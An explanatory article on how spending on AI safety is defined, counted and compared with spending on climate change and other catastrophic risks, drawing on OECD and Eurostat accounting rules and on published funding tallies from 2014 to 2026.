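# What counts as AI safety spending when AI risk is compared with other catastrophic risks

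## How spending on different risks is compared

AI safety is the work of reducing harm from artificial intelligence systems, whether from misuse, accidents, or systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Some of that work aims to reduce catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on a global scale, up to human extinction. People often claim that the world spends hundreds or thousands of times more on climate change or pandemics than on AI safety.

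People still disagree about how large the danger from AI is. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described researchers who put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher, and the public alarm that followed when millions of people learned of such estimates in September 2026. To decide whether to spend more on a danger, a donor or government needs to know roughly how much money it already gets, as well as how large it is.

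### What the comparisons are for

People usually cite a spending ratio to show that a risk is neglected, that a budget is too small, or that an institution has its priorities wrong. These are separate conclusions, and each needs a premise besides the ratio.

A neglected risk is one that gets few resources for its size. The term comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference page on the movement's main discussion site, traces the idea to Holden Karnofsky's work around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt developed a quantitative version, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours adopted. It has three factors:

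- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra person or dollar, because the intermediate units cancel. Existing spending affects neglectedness, which is the percentage by which an extra person or dollar increases a field's resources. A further million dollars adds 1% to a field that has $100 million and 0.001% to a field that has $100 billion. So if two problems are equally important and equally tractable, an extra dollar does more good in the field with less money, by a factor equal to the ratio of their spending. On these assumptions, the claim that climate change gets 1,000 times as much money as AI safety implies that the next dollar would do 1,000 times as much good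 in AI safety.

Treating tractability as constant while a field grows is a strong assumption. It holds only if each 1% increase in resources solves the same share of the problem, however much has already been spent. Progress then rises with the logarithm of spending. The EA Forum page acknowledges that the framework suits problems with diminishing returns, especially logarithmic ones. Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with a factor they call leverage, which also covers constant or increasing returns.

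*Against neglectedness* goes further and disputes that diminishing returns are a safe default. Work on some problems, such as inventing a vaccine or, on some views, making an advanced AI system safe, yields almost nothing until the last piece is in place. For those problems, the essay argues, every dollar spent on the way to the breakthrough is worth the same. Early groundwork can also raise the value of later money by revealing which approaches are worth funding. The essay also criticizes 80,000 Hours for having listed the US government's roughly $8 billion a year of direct climate spending among the arguments against working on climate change, and argues that no entrepreneur would see an injection of cash into a market as a reason against entering it. Caspar Oesterheld added in a comment that returns diminish more slowly when a problem is big. 80,000 Hours conceded in a reply that such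 points probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change, but denied that they reverse the order.

The word "neglected" also has several meanings. In *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, Oesterheld (2020) collected three definitions from 80,000 Hours' own pages. The first calls a cause neglected if more resources would lead to more promising projects, and the second if you care about it much more than the rest of society does. The third is a measure of how many people or dollars the problem gets now. Only the third can be looked up in a budget, but people who cite it generally want to show that more money would do good, which is a different question.

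An argument that a budget is too small needs a standard for what would be enough. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) argues that AI safety remains underfunded relative to the scale of the risks, using climate philanthropy as one point of comparison. Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, used nuclear power as his comparison when he told 程 (2026), in *专访张宏江*, that research money for AI safety is far from enough. He recalled a professor asking a meeting in Oxford what share of research spending on nuclear plants goes to their safety. The interviewer guessed 95%. This comparison is about how one industry divides its money, so it does not depend on what the world spends on climate change.

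AI safety and a field that gets far more money can both be underfunded. Climate Policy Initiative (2026), a research group that tracks climate finance, counted more than $2 trillion of it for 2024 and estimated the need at $6.2 trillion or more a year by 2035.

Critics of an institution's priorities sometimes infer its beliefs from its budget. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter to policymakers, argues that if a government spends 8,000 times more on its military than on AI alignment (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend), it must believe AI risk is 8,000 times smaller than military risk. By the letter's estimate, such a government would have to put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills one person in ten below 0.001%.

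Suppose that spending x on a risk yields V × log x in benefits, where V combines the size of the risk with how readily money reduces it. A planner with a fixed budget would then spend on each risk in proportion to V, because that makes the marginal benefit, V/x, equal for every risk. An 8,000-to-1 budget ratio would therefore imply an 8,000-to-1 judgement about V. An official could spend little on AI safety despite thinking AI very dangerous, because they also think money can't yet buy much protection from it. The military also has purposes other than preventing catastrophe, so its whole budget is a doubtful measure of what a government spends to avoid one.

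Critics of AI safety use spending totals for the opposite purpose. According to Fortune (2025), the White House adviser David Sacks drew on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt to argue that a small circle of donors had manufactured public distrust of AI. By her count, those donors had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or mitigate existential risk from AI. Both sides could accept that figure and still disagree about whether it is large, since it is far more than the budget of an ordinary campaign but far less than climate finance.

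### The arithmetic of a ratio

Every total in these arguments has the same form. Someone lists the items of spending, decides how much of each to count, and adds up the results:

S = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Here S is spending on a risk, each a is the amount spent on one item, and each w is that item's inclusion weight, between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 counts the whole amount, 0 leaves it out, and 0.5 attributes half of it to reducing the risk. Any overlooked item has a weight of 0 by default.

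The choice of weights can change the total considerably. Suppose a country spends $10 million in one year on research into controlling advanced AI systems, $30 million on testing AI products for both safety and quality, and $100 million on computer security at AI companies. A narrow count, which includes only work whose main purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk, might include only the $10 million. A broad count, which also includes work with other main purposes, would reach $140 million. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the total is 10 + 15 + 10 = $35 million. The next section covers the rules for choosing among these counts.

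The comparison ratio is spending on the other risk divided by spending on AI:

R = S_other / S_AI

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

log R = log S_other − log S_AI

Log R is the log of the climate total minus the log of the AI total, and in base-10 logarithms a change of one unit is a factor of ten. If a more generous rule raises the climate total tenfold and a stricter rule cuts the AI total to a tenth, log R rises by 1 + 1 = 2, and the ratio grows a hundredfold. If the same rule inflates both totals tenfold, the changes cancel and R stays the same. This is why the comparison needs matched definitions, with the same rule for inclusion on both sides. A shared rule may still be a poor one, but it is less likely to produce a large ratio by itself.

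### A worked example

An answer on the Effective Altruism Forum offers a typical comparison. Its author compared the $140 million that Open Philanthropy had given over all time to its programme on potential risks from advanced AI with an estimate of about $500 billion a year in climate-related financing, and described the second figure as around 10,000 times the first. The author suggested that even a reader who thought climate change was the more pressing problem might agree that AI safety was much more neglected.

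The division doesn't give 10,000. It gives

$500 billion / $140 million ≈ 3,600

so the answer overstated its own ratio by a factor of about 2.8. In the context this is a small slip, a little under half an order of magnitude. The two figures differ in kind, and those differences matter more.

The ratio compares Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety with the whole world's spending on the other risk. It is too large because other donors, governments and AI companies also spent money on AI safety. If Open Philanthropy had provided half of all AI safety spending, using the full total would halve the ratio to about 1,800.

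The $140 million is also a cumulative sum, while the $500 billion is a yearly flow, which makes the ratio too small. If the funder had given the $140 million evenly over five years, for example, the yearly figure would have been $28 million and the ratio about 17,900. Because a cumulative sum can only grow, its ratio to the same $500 billion would fall every year even if the funder never increased its annual giving. A later version of the programme's page, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, reported more than $450 million in over 320 grants, which lowers the ratio to about 1,100.

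The comparison also mixes grants with investment. The AI figure is money given away, while climate finance includes capital from people and firms who expect a return, and purchases that households make partly for their own benefit. An investor who builds a solar farm to sell electricity reduces emissions but does not make the kind of sacrifice a donor makes. A measure of society's concern about climate change could therefore count only part of the farm's price. Counting all of it, a weight of 1, raises the ratio of climate to AI spending.

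The answer's author also thought that only a little of the $140 million counted as AI spending paid for technical safety research. Most of the money had gone to OpenAI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The author noted that OpenAI's safety team was small, and considered the centre more concerned with arms races and international power struggles in the short term. If a quarter of the money paid for technical safety research, the AI total falls to $35 million and the ratio rises to about 14,300.

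### Choices behind every ratio

The mismatches in this example come from choices that anyone who calculates a ratio has to make, knowingly or not.

| Choice | The $140 million for AI | The $500 billion for climate |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks from advanced AI | Climate change as a whole |
| Purpose | Grants from a programme on catastrophic risk | Financing related to climate |
| Spender | One philanthropic funder | The world |
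| Period | All years up to the time of writing | One year |
| Kind of money | Grants | Climate financing, including investment |

Spending can be compared between whole problems or between individual solutions. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues for counting the people and dollars devoted to a solution. A field with billions of dollars may contain a promising approach that gets almost nothing, and a ratio of spending on whole problems will not show it.

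Purpose is harder to determine from a budget, because labels are an imperfect guide to it. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* described the funder's AI programme as a response to misuse, accidents and harmful societal effects that could plausibly amount to a global catastrophe. In October 2025 the funder renamed the programme Navigating Transformative AI. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) explained that the vast majority of the work was still aimed at catastrophic risk, but that the programme might also fund work on realising AI's benefits. Counting the entire programme as AI safety spending will therefore include some money with a different aim, though probably only a small part so far.

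The ratio can change by more than a factor of ten depending on whose spending is counted. Coefficient Giving compared only philanthropic funding. It put climate funding at about $9–15 billion in 2023 and estimated that this was roughly 20 times the funding for AI safety and security in 2024, which implies $450–750 million for AI. These figures are much more comparable than those in the forum answer, although they are still one year apart, and their ratio is about 180 times smaller than the forum answer's 3,600. The comparison leaves out spending by companies and governments, so it doesn't measure total spending on either risk.

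The choice of period matters most when spending on one of the risks is growing fast. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. If spending on another risk stayed constant, the ratio of that spending to Coefficient Giving's AI commitments would be about six times as large using 2024 figures as using 2026 figures.

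Besides separating grants from investment, comparisons need to account for when money is counted. Funders often announce money long before recipients spend it, and a total may use either date. India's *Methodological Considerations on the Climate Policy Initiative's Global Landscape of Climate Finance* criticizes the $2 trillion climate figure for recording commitments rather than money already paid out. AI grants present the same difficulty. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical AI safety laboratory. A total based on commitments would include the full amount in the year of the decision, while a total based on spending would include perhaps half of it that year.

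## Four tests for deciding what counts

The totals of $10 million, $35 million and $140 million in the earlier example differed only in their inclusion weights. There are four common ways to choose a weight: by what the spender calls the item, by its main purpose, by the share of it that goes to reducing the risk, and by whether it actually reduces the risk. Government statisticians have faced similar choices about research, environmental protection and climate aid.

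An invented budget makes the differences easier to see. Suppose an AI company spends $10 million on four items:

- $2 million on a team that does alignment research
- $3 million on a security team, which mostly protects customer data and the company's network, but whose written plan also includes stopping thieves from copying the company's most capable model
- $1 million on a compliance office, which does what AI law requires and no more
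- $4 million on training the company's next commercial model, with a stated aim of making it refuse dangerous requests more reliably

### By label

The label test counts whatever the spender calls safety. It needs only a published budget or list of grants, and two people who use the same documents should get the same total. If the company's annual report puts the alignment team, the compliance office and the training project under "AI safety", and the security team under "information technology", the total is 2 + 1 + 4 = $7 million.

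This test misses relevant work that has another name. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an aid database in which donors code each activity by the economic or social sector it supports. One sector is "general environment protection", but water, energy and farming projects can protect the environment too. The OECD's handbook for donors, *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), warns that sector codes alone can't track this kind of support.

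Relying on labels can also mean counting work that doesn't belong. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international guide to measuring research and development (R&D), counts a pilot plant as R&D while its main purpose is to gain experience and collect engineering data. Once the plant switches to normal commercial production, it no longer counts, even if its owner still calls it a pilot plant. The manual also excludes the first units of a mass-production run, even if a firm loosely describes them as prototypes.

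Statisticians still use labels when they have no better evidence. *Primary and secondary purpose* (De la Fuente and Pizarro, 2025), a draft guidance note for the United Nations' environmental accounting standard, cites the example of a government programme that improves health by getting more people to play sport. Under European guidance, statisticians should pick one main function if they have no physical indicator for splitting the cost between health and recreation. If the main function is unclear, they can check whether the health or sport ministry is paying.

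### By primary purpose

The primary-purpose test counts an item in full if its main aim is to reduce the risk, and otherwise leaves it out. This produces a narrow count and requires evidence of why someone spent the money.

Environmental accounts have long used this rule. *Environmental protection expenditure accounts* (2017), a handbook from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, covers activities whose main purpose is to prevent, reduce or eliminate pollution or other damage to the environment. Energy saving counts only to the extent that it mainly aims at environmental protection, and recycling only to the extent that it replaces waste management. The handbook leaves out activities that benefit the environment but mainly meet a firm's technical needs or its internal requirements for hygiene, safety or security.

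By the same reasoning, the company's security team doesn't count, because it mainly protects the business. Neither does the training project, whose main product is a model to sell, or the compliance office, which exists to keep the company within the law. Only the alignment team counts, for a total of $2 million.

The compliance office is a closer call than it looks. De la Fuente and Pizarro define purpose as the motive of whoever carries out the activity or spends the money, but they acknowledge that motives are hard to observe. They therefore list other kinds of evidence:

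- the technical nature of the activity, meaning its inputs, process and output
- stated intentions or presumed effects
- the purpose written into legislation
- the real effect on the environment

If the compliance office follows a law meant to prevent AI catastrophes, counting spending by the law's purpose would include the office's $1 million and raise the total to $3 million, while counting by the company's own motive would exclude that money.

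De la Fuente and Pizarro prefer the technical nature test because it is the most neutral. Under this test, an activity that by its nature reduces pressure on the environment can count whatever its motive. In practice, statisticians draw up lists of qualifying activities so that they don't have to investigate every transaction, and a test that is nominally about motives becomes mostly a test of the kind of work. A similar list for AI might include research on detecting deception by AI systems and exclude ordinary fraud detection, regardless of what either team hoped to achieve.

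The Frascati Manual also relies on features of the work. To count as R&D, an activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Routine blood tests for medical checks are not R&D, but a special programme of blood tests for patients taking a new drug is. The OECD includes the creation of original encryption or security techniques. It excludes the use of standard methods of security verification, routine compliance with regulations, and routine tests, even when research staff carry them out. Purpose settles some remaining cases. A research institute's testing or quality control counts only if it is done primarily for R&D.

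These rules could apply almost unchanged to a total for AI safety research. Developing a way to test whether a model can help build a weapon would count, while running the finished test on each new model would not. A total for all protection against AI risk should include both, because routine work can prevent disasters. Routine inspections of a nuclear plant, for example, are safety spending even though they aren't research.

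The main weakness of the primary-purpose test is that it counts each expenditure in full or not at all. De la Fuente and Pizarro illustrate this with six expenditures of 10 each. Four have a primary environmental purpose, so the total is 40. The test may overcount, because some of those four also serve other purposes, and undercount, because it excludes the other two, which serve the environment as a secondary purpose. One of their alternatives adds secondary purposes at full value and gives 70, which is more than the 60 spent, because one expenditure has two secondary purposes and is counted twice. Dividing each expenditure among its purposes gives 60.

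As further evidence of an undercount, they point out that environmental activities come to only 1–2% of GDP in European accounts, which seems low given how important policymakers consider the environment. This is weak evidence, because policymakers can care about something and still spend little on it. People who call AI safety neglected often make that complaint.

### By weight

A weighted count can include part of an item rather than all or none of it. There are several ways to choose the fraction for each item.

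The most principled is to count only the extra cost of pursuing the aim. If an item costs C, and a version without the aim would have cost C₀, its weight is

w = (C − C₀) / C

The OECD applies this idea to expensive prototypes that also do an ordinary job, such as the first of a new line of nuclear power stations. Only the extra cost due to their experimental nature counts as R&D. De la Fuente and Pizarro suggest treating an electric car the same way, by comparing its price with that of an equivalent petrol or diesel car.

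Suppose the company's $4 million training project would have cost $3.4 million without the extra work on refusals. The safety aim then accounts for $0.6 million, a weight of 0.15. Nobody built the other model, so its cost is an estimate. The method also gives a weight of zero when the safer version costs no more, even if safety was a reason for choosing it. This problem often arises with work that makes AI both safer and more capable, and a later section deals with it.

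#### Grades and percentages

Donors of climate aid use a rougher method. In the OECD's aid database they grade each activity with Rio markers, which take their name from the three environmental conventions that came out of the 1992 Rio summit. Separate markers cover mitigation, which means reducing emissions or removing greenhouse gases from the air, and adaptation to the effects of climate change. There are three grades:

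- **Principal (2):** the objective is fundamental to the activity, and the donor would not have funded it otherwise.
- **Significant (1):** the activity has other main objectives, but the donor designed or adjusted it to help with climate change as well.
- **Not targeted (0):** the donor examined the activity and found that it did not target the objective in any significant way.

Donors leave the field empty if they haven't assessed the activity, so a zero means they assessed it and chose that score. Most totals for AI safety spending would be more useful with the same distinction.

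The donor grades an activity on the objectives stated in its documents, not on its results or side effects. A project that helps hospitals deal with diseases that climate change is making more common can receive the adaptation marker only if its documents refer to climate change. A project that does no more than avoid environmental harm or obey local environmental law usually receives a grade of "not targeted".

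Because a grade applies to the whole activity, including parts that have less to do with climate, the OECD calls the markers descriptive rather than strictly quantitative. But governments also have to report amounts of money under the UN climate convention, so most of them turn the grades into percentages.

The OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied* (2024) describes how 30 donors did this for 2021–22. Twenty used mainly fixed percentages, and all of these except Switzerland (85%) counted principal activities at 100%. For significant activities, Canada used 30%, the EU 40%, and Germany and Japan 50%, while Czechia, Iceland, Poland and Slovenia used 100%. A $100 million project with a significant climate objective could therefore add $30 million to Canada's climate finance or $100 million to Poland's.

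Other donors assess each activity separately, and their results suggest that the usual fixed percentages are generous. France's development agency estimates a project's climate share first, then marks the project as significant if the share is 5% to just under 50% and principal if it is 50% or more. Its most common shares for significant activities were 22% for adaptation and 23% for mitigation. Finland's were 20% and 10%. The Netherlands normally uses 40%, but when it assessed a few larger programmes individually, it gave them between 1% and 27%. These countries fund different projects, so the comparison isn't exact, but all of these case-by-case figures are below even Canada's 30%.

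Applied to the invented budget, the marker rules make alignment research principal. The security team and the training project are significant, because their documents state a safety aim but the company would have paid for both anyway. The compliance office only follows the law, so its grade is "not targeted". With the EU's percentages, the total is

2 × 1 + 3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0 + 4 × 0.4 = $4.8 million

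Canada's percentages would give $4.1 million, Germany's $5.5 million and Poland's $9 million.

#### Shares from patents and publications

When nobody can grade individual items, a statistician can start from a much larger total and estimate what fraction of it counts. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to estimate how much the EU invests in AI as a whole. It takes economy-wide figures for categories such as computer hardware, research and training, and multiplies each by an "AI intensity coefficient", a proxy for the share that concerns AI.

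The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* lists the proxies used as coefficients to estimate how much of each type of spending goes to AI. For computer hardware, the coefficient is AI's share of all patents in information and communication technology. For university teachers' pay, it is the share of university programmes that are about AI. For research, it is based on AI's shares of patents and publications. If a country spent €20 billion on computer hardware and 5% of its information and communication technology patents concerned AI, the method would count €1 billion as AI investment.

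The result for the EU in 2023 was €257 billion, within a range of €220–294 billion. This range reflects uncertainty about the inputs but not about the definition of AI investment, which here includes skills, data, equipment and brands. Research and development made up 13% of the total, about €33 billion. An earlier estimate by AI Watch, a project of the European Commission, put the EU's AI investment in 2020 at €12.7–16 billion. Even if the upper figure had grown by 28% a year, the fastest rate AI Watch gave for the year before, it would have reached only about €34 billion by 2023. Faster growth could explain some of the remaining gap, but much of it probably comes from the change in method and definition.

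The same technique could produce a figure for AI safety. If 2% of AI papers were about safety and the world spent $100 billion on AI research, the estimate for safety research would be $2 billion. But this assumes that safety papers cost as much as other AI papers. If they cost a tenth as much, perhaps because they need less computing power, the true figure would be about $200 million. Fonteneau and colleagues acknowledge that their proxies have limits. For a field as small as AI safety, this kind of error could be larger than the range they give for AI as a whole.

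### By effect

The effect test counts any spending that lowers the risk, regardless of its aim. It requires an estimate of how much risk there would have been without each item.

Suppose a reviewer looks back at the company's budget several years later. Half of the alignment money paid for ideas that led nowhere, so only the other $1 million counts. The security team stopped thieves from copying the model, and the compliance office found a dangerous fault during a routine check, so both count in full. Users soon learned to get around the model's refusals, so the training project counts for nothing. The total is $5 million.

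| Item ($ million) | Spent | Label | Primary purpose | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Security team | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Compliance office | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Training project | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **7** | **2** | **4.8** | **5** |

The weighted total and the effect total are almost equal, but the training project makes up a third of the weighted total and none of the effect total. Agreement between two totals is therefore not good evidence that they include the same items.

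Other reviewers could disagree about the effects. One might think the thieves couldn't have used the model and someone would soon have found the fault anyway, which cuts the total to $1 million. Another might accept everything the first reviewer counted but argue that the refusals also deterred enough amateurs to matter, which raises it to $9 million. More data might settle some of this, but when a catastrophe doesn't happen, there is little evidence of who prevented it or whether it would have happened at all.

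Official statisticians mostly avoid this test. De la Fuente and Pizarro treat actual effects as a last resort, because such effects appear only after the event and can vary from case to case. The test also works poorly for research, where failure is normal. Under the Frascati Manual, a project with negative results still counts as R&D. Counting expected effects instead of actual ones would give failed research some credit, but the reviewer would have to rely on a forecast.

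It is also hard to know where to stop counting. A recession can reduce carbon emissions, but nobody would call its cost climate spending. Similarly, an electricity shortage that delays new data centres might reduce AI risk. Some items may also increase the risk. If the training project made the model more dangerous overall, a reviewer who wanted the net effect would have to subtract it, and the result would no longer be the amount spent on safety.

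Despite these problems, the effect test fits the neglectedness argument best, because that argument depends on how much useful work others have already done. Fixing a security flaw reduces the work that remains, even if a company did it to protect its profits. Someone who wants to infer a government's priorities from its budget needs the primary-purpose test instead, because an unintended benefit isn't evidence of what the government was trying to do.

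### How each test can be gamed

Spenders can easily change a label without changing the work it describes. If the company moved its security team into the safety division, its label total would rise from $7 million to $10 million. A spender can also drop the word "safety" when it becomes unpopular.

A stated purpose is slightly harder to invent, because someone has to write it down before the money is spent. The OECD checks the titles and descriptions of aid projects and asks donors to revise those with no clear link to an environmental objective. This check catches missing explanations more easily than insincere ones, and donors misapply the markers, as the section on climate spending describes. An AI company could likewise claim a safety purpose for every model it trains by adding a paragraph to each plan.

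With fixed percentages, that paragraph can change the amount reported. Under the EU's coefficients, moving a $100 million project from "not targeted" to "significant" adds $40 million to reported climate finance, even if the project itself barely changes. To discourage this, the OECD tells donors that very limited measures, such as greening a school's roof during a renovation, are more likely to be "not targeted". In the invented budget, the training project's stated aim adds $1.6 million to the total.

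Renaming a project doesn't improve its effect, but a company can commission a favourable study of that effect, and its critics can commission an unfavourable one. A company that wants to look responsible benefits from a broad count of its safety spending, while a campaigner who wants to show that AI safety is neglected benefits from a narrow one.

Publishing the weights makes these choices easier to check. The OECD first surveyed donors about the weights they use in 2018, when 11 took part. Its aid database is public, so a reader who thinks Poland is wrong to count significant projects in full can find those projects and recount them at 40%. A reader can do the same for an AI safety total only if its author has listed the items and their weights.

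## Published totals for AI safety spending and what each includes

The best-known totals for AI safety spending come from people in and around the field, who work from grant databases, staff numbers and guesses. Their figures have grown from under $7 million for 2016 to more than $1.8 billion for 2026. Much of that growth is real, but the people counting also changed which spenders they included and when they recorded the money, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

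### The first surveys

Farquhar (2017), in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, added up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. He estimated the share where only part of an organisation's work fitted. His totals were $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016, with a loose forecast of $10.5 million for 2017. In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California did almost all of the work. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme.

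Farquhar's narrow count left out near-term AI policy and mainstream computer science research on topics such as verification, even though some of it might prove useful, because its relevance was hard to judge and its budgets were hard to find.

He also tried to count money in the year people did the work it funded, rather than when the funder announced it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, awarded a round of AI safety grants in 2015. Farquhar assumed that researchers spent none of this money in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. Most later counts include the whole grant at once.

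He estimated company spending by multiplying a rough number of safety researchers by $300,000 each, including overheads and computing. He thought Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, which comes to about $1 million a year. He warned that this method could exaggerate growth, because a modestly paid researcher who left a nonprofit for OpenAI could cost about ten times as much in his estimate without a similar rise in output.

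Two estimates for the following years were larger and less detailed. 80,000 Hours estimated that the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020.

### McAleese's overview and the rival tallies for 2024

Stephen McAleese published a fuller overview in 2023 and later added data for 2024. He counted research on risks from advanced AI and left out work on unemployment, fairness, privacy and disinformation. Most of his data came from the grant lists of funders associated with effective altruism. For 2023 he attributed about $46 million to Open Philanthropy, $30 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and $4.3 million to the Long-Term Future Fund, which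 makes small grants to individuals and new projects.

Companies don't appear in grant lists, so McAleese asked what their safety teams would cost if they were nonprofits:

cost = number of safety staff × median salary × 2

The doubling covers taxes, benefits, offices and computing. He chose it after looking at the tax returns of two nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where total expenses were 1.6 times wages, and Redwood Research, where they were 3.3 times wages. He guessed that teams had 5–20 people each at DeepMind and OpenAI, 10–40 at Anthropic and 5–15 at Conjecture, a smaller London company, with median salaries between $150,000 and $360,000. The resulting estimate was $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million.

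The midpoints of McAleese's team-size ranges imply a wage bill of about $16.6 million. Doubling it gives $33 million, close to his estimate. Redwood's ratio would give $55 million and the other institute's would give $27 million, so the choice of multiplier matters about as much as all his uncertainty about staff numbers. McAleese thought his estimate was probably too low, because a company like OpenAI spends much more on computing than a nonprofit does. Company disclosures from 2026, examined in a later section, provide better evidence.

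His estimate for universities was even weaker. He settled on about $1 million in a normal year, from a range of $220,000 to $64 million. The low end includes only academics connected to effective altruism, while the high end adds everyone else whose work might qualify.

The comments on the overview contain two totals for 2024. One reader used the post and a few other sources to project $189 million, and noted that the projection didn't account for uncertainty. McAleese later went through that year's grants and got $111.2 million.

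| 2024, $ million | Reader's projection | McAleese |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 80 | 63.6 |
| Future of Life Institute | 30 | 5 |
| Safety teams at AI companies | 30 | – |
| UK government taskforce | 20 | – |
| Tallinn, or the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 20 | 13.2 |
| US National Science Foundation | 5 | 10 |
| OpenAI's grants to outside researchers | – | 9.9 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2 | 4 |
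| AI Safety Fund, run for AI companies | – | 3 |
| Others | 2 | 2.5 |
| **Total** | **189** | **111.2** |

Company teams and the British taskforce account for $50 million of the $78 million gap. McAleese estimated company spending at $32 million but didn't include it in this table. Adding it would bring his total to about $143 million.

The Future of Life Institute accounts for another $25 million. It received a large gift of cryptocurrency in 2021. The reader's projection assumed that the institute could sell it for $300 million and spend the proceeds over ten years, and another comment suggested 10% a year of more than $500 million. Someone else in the discussion doubted that the institute would spend anything like $30 million in 2024. That doubt was probably justified, because dividing an endowment by ten is a poor way to predict grants. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a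 regularly updated guide from a platform for funding projects, lists only $7.08 million in grants from the institute for 2025.

Both tallies probably understated the largest funder's contribution. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) says it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, which is 2.6 times McAleese's figure for the same funder and year. Replacing his figure with this one raises his total to about $216 million. The difference may come partly from scope, since field-building includes courses and events as well as research, and partly from grants missing from the public database.

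Coefficient Giving's comparison with climate philanthropy implies an even higher figure of $450–750 million for AI safety and security philanthropy in 2024. The funder knows about many private grants, and because it was arguing that the field needed more money, it had no obvious reason to overstate existing funding. But it gave only a rounded ratio, not a list of grants, so nobody else can check what it counted. The estimates for 2024 differ by a factor of almost seven, although all of them come from people who consider AI risk important.

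### The funder bulletin

Manifund's bulletin is the most detailed recent guide to philanthropic funding. It lists what each funder gave in 2025 and what Manifund expects it to give in 2026, as of 1 November 2026.

| $ million | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
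| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
| **Sum of the rows** | **566** | **1,852** |

Manifund doesn't add up the rows itself, and it describes many of the numbers as best guesses. It gives no 2025 figure for Astralis, although Astralis said in 2026 that it had raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months.

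The $409 million for Coefficient Giving combines its $324 million AI fund with an $85 million fund for opportunities across global catastrophic risks, so some of that fund's grants may concern other dangers. The public list is also incomplete. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building alone, more than its database shows for the entire AI fund. Manifund's total could therefore be too high or too low. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, Muehlhauser (2026) expected about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures, the funder's main partner, plus more from dozens of other donors whom Coefficient Giving advises.

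Grants from general foundations are easy to miss. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants, totalling $450,000, for meetings at which leading scientists discuss AI risks. The foundation filed one under special initiatives and the other under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance", and a person searching for AI safety programmes wouldn't think to check either. A few omissions of this size hardly affect a total of $1.85 billion, but the rows also exclude what companies and governments spend on their own staff, which could affect it far more.

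Manifund also maintains a larger database called Trace. *Announcing Trace* reported $2.8 billion in AI safety funding since 2003 when the database launched in August 2026. By November the total was $3.5 billion. Like the $140 million in the forum comparison with climate finance, this total is cumulative, and it can grow when someone adds an old grant. Manifund uses AI to assign most of the cause labels and makes its own estimates for funders that don't report. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, individual grants make up only 9% of the recorded money. Trace lists an estimated $25 million in giving by this fund in 2026, while the bulletin lists $40 million.

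### Government money

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, the predecessor of the UK AI Security Institute. The reader who projected $189 million for 2024 couldn't tell how many years the money was for, and included $20 million for it in the projection. If spent in one year, the money would have been about $125 million, more than McAleese's total for 2024. Over five years it would have been $25 million a year.

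The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million for research. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but nobody has published how much each gave, so the £27 million can't be split into separate totals for governments, companies and philanthropists. Counting only the fund would also leave out the institute's spending on its own researchers and tests.

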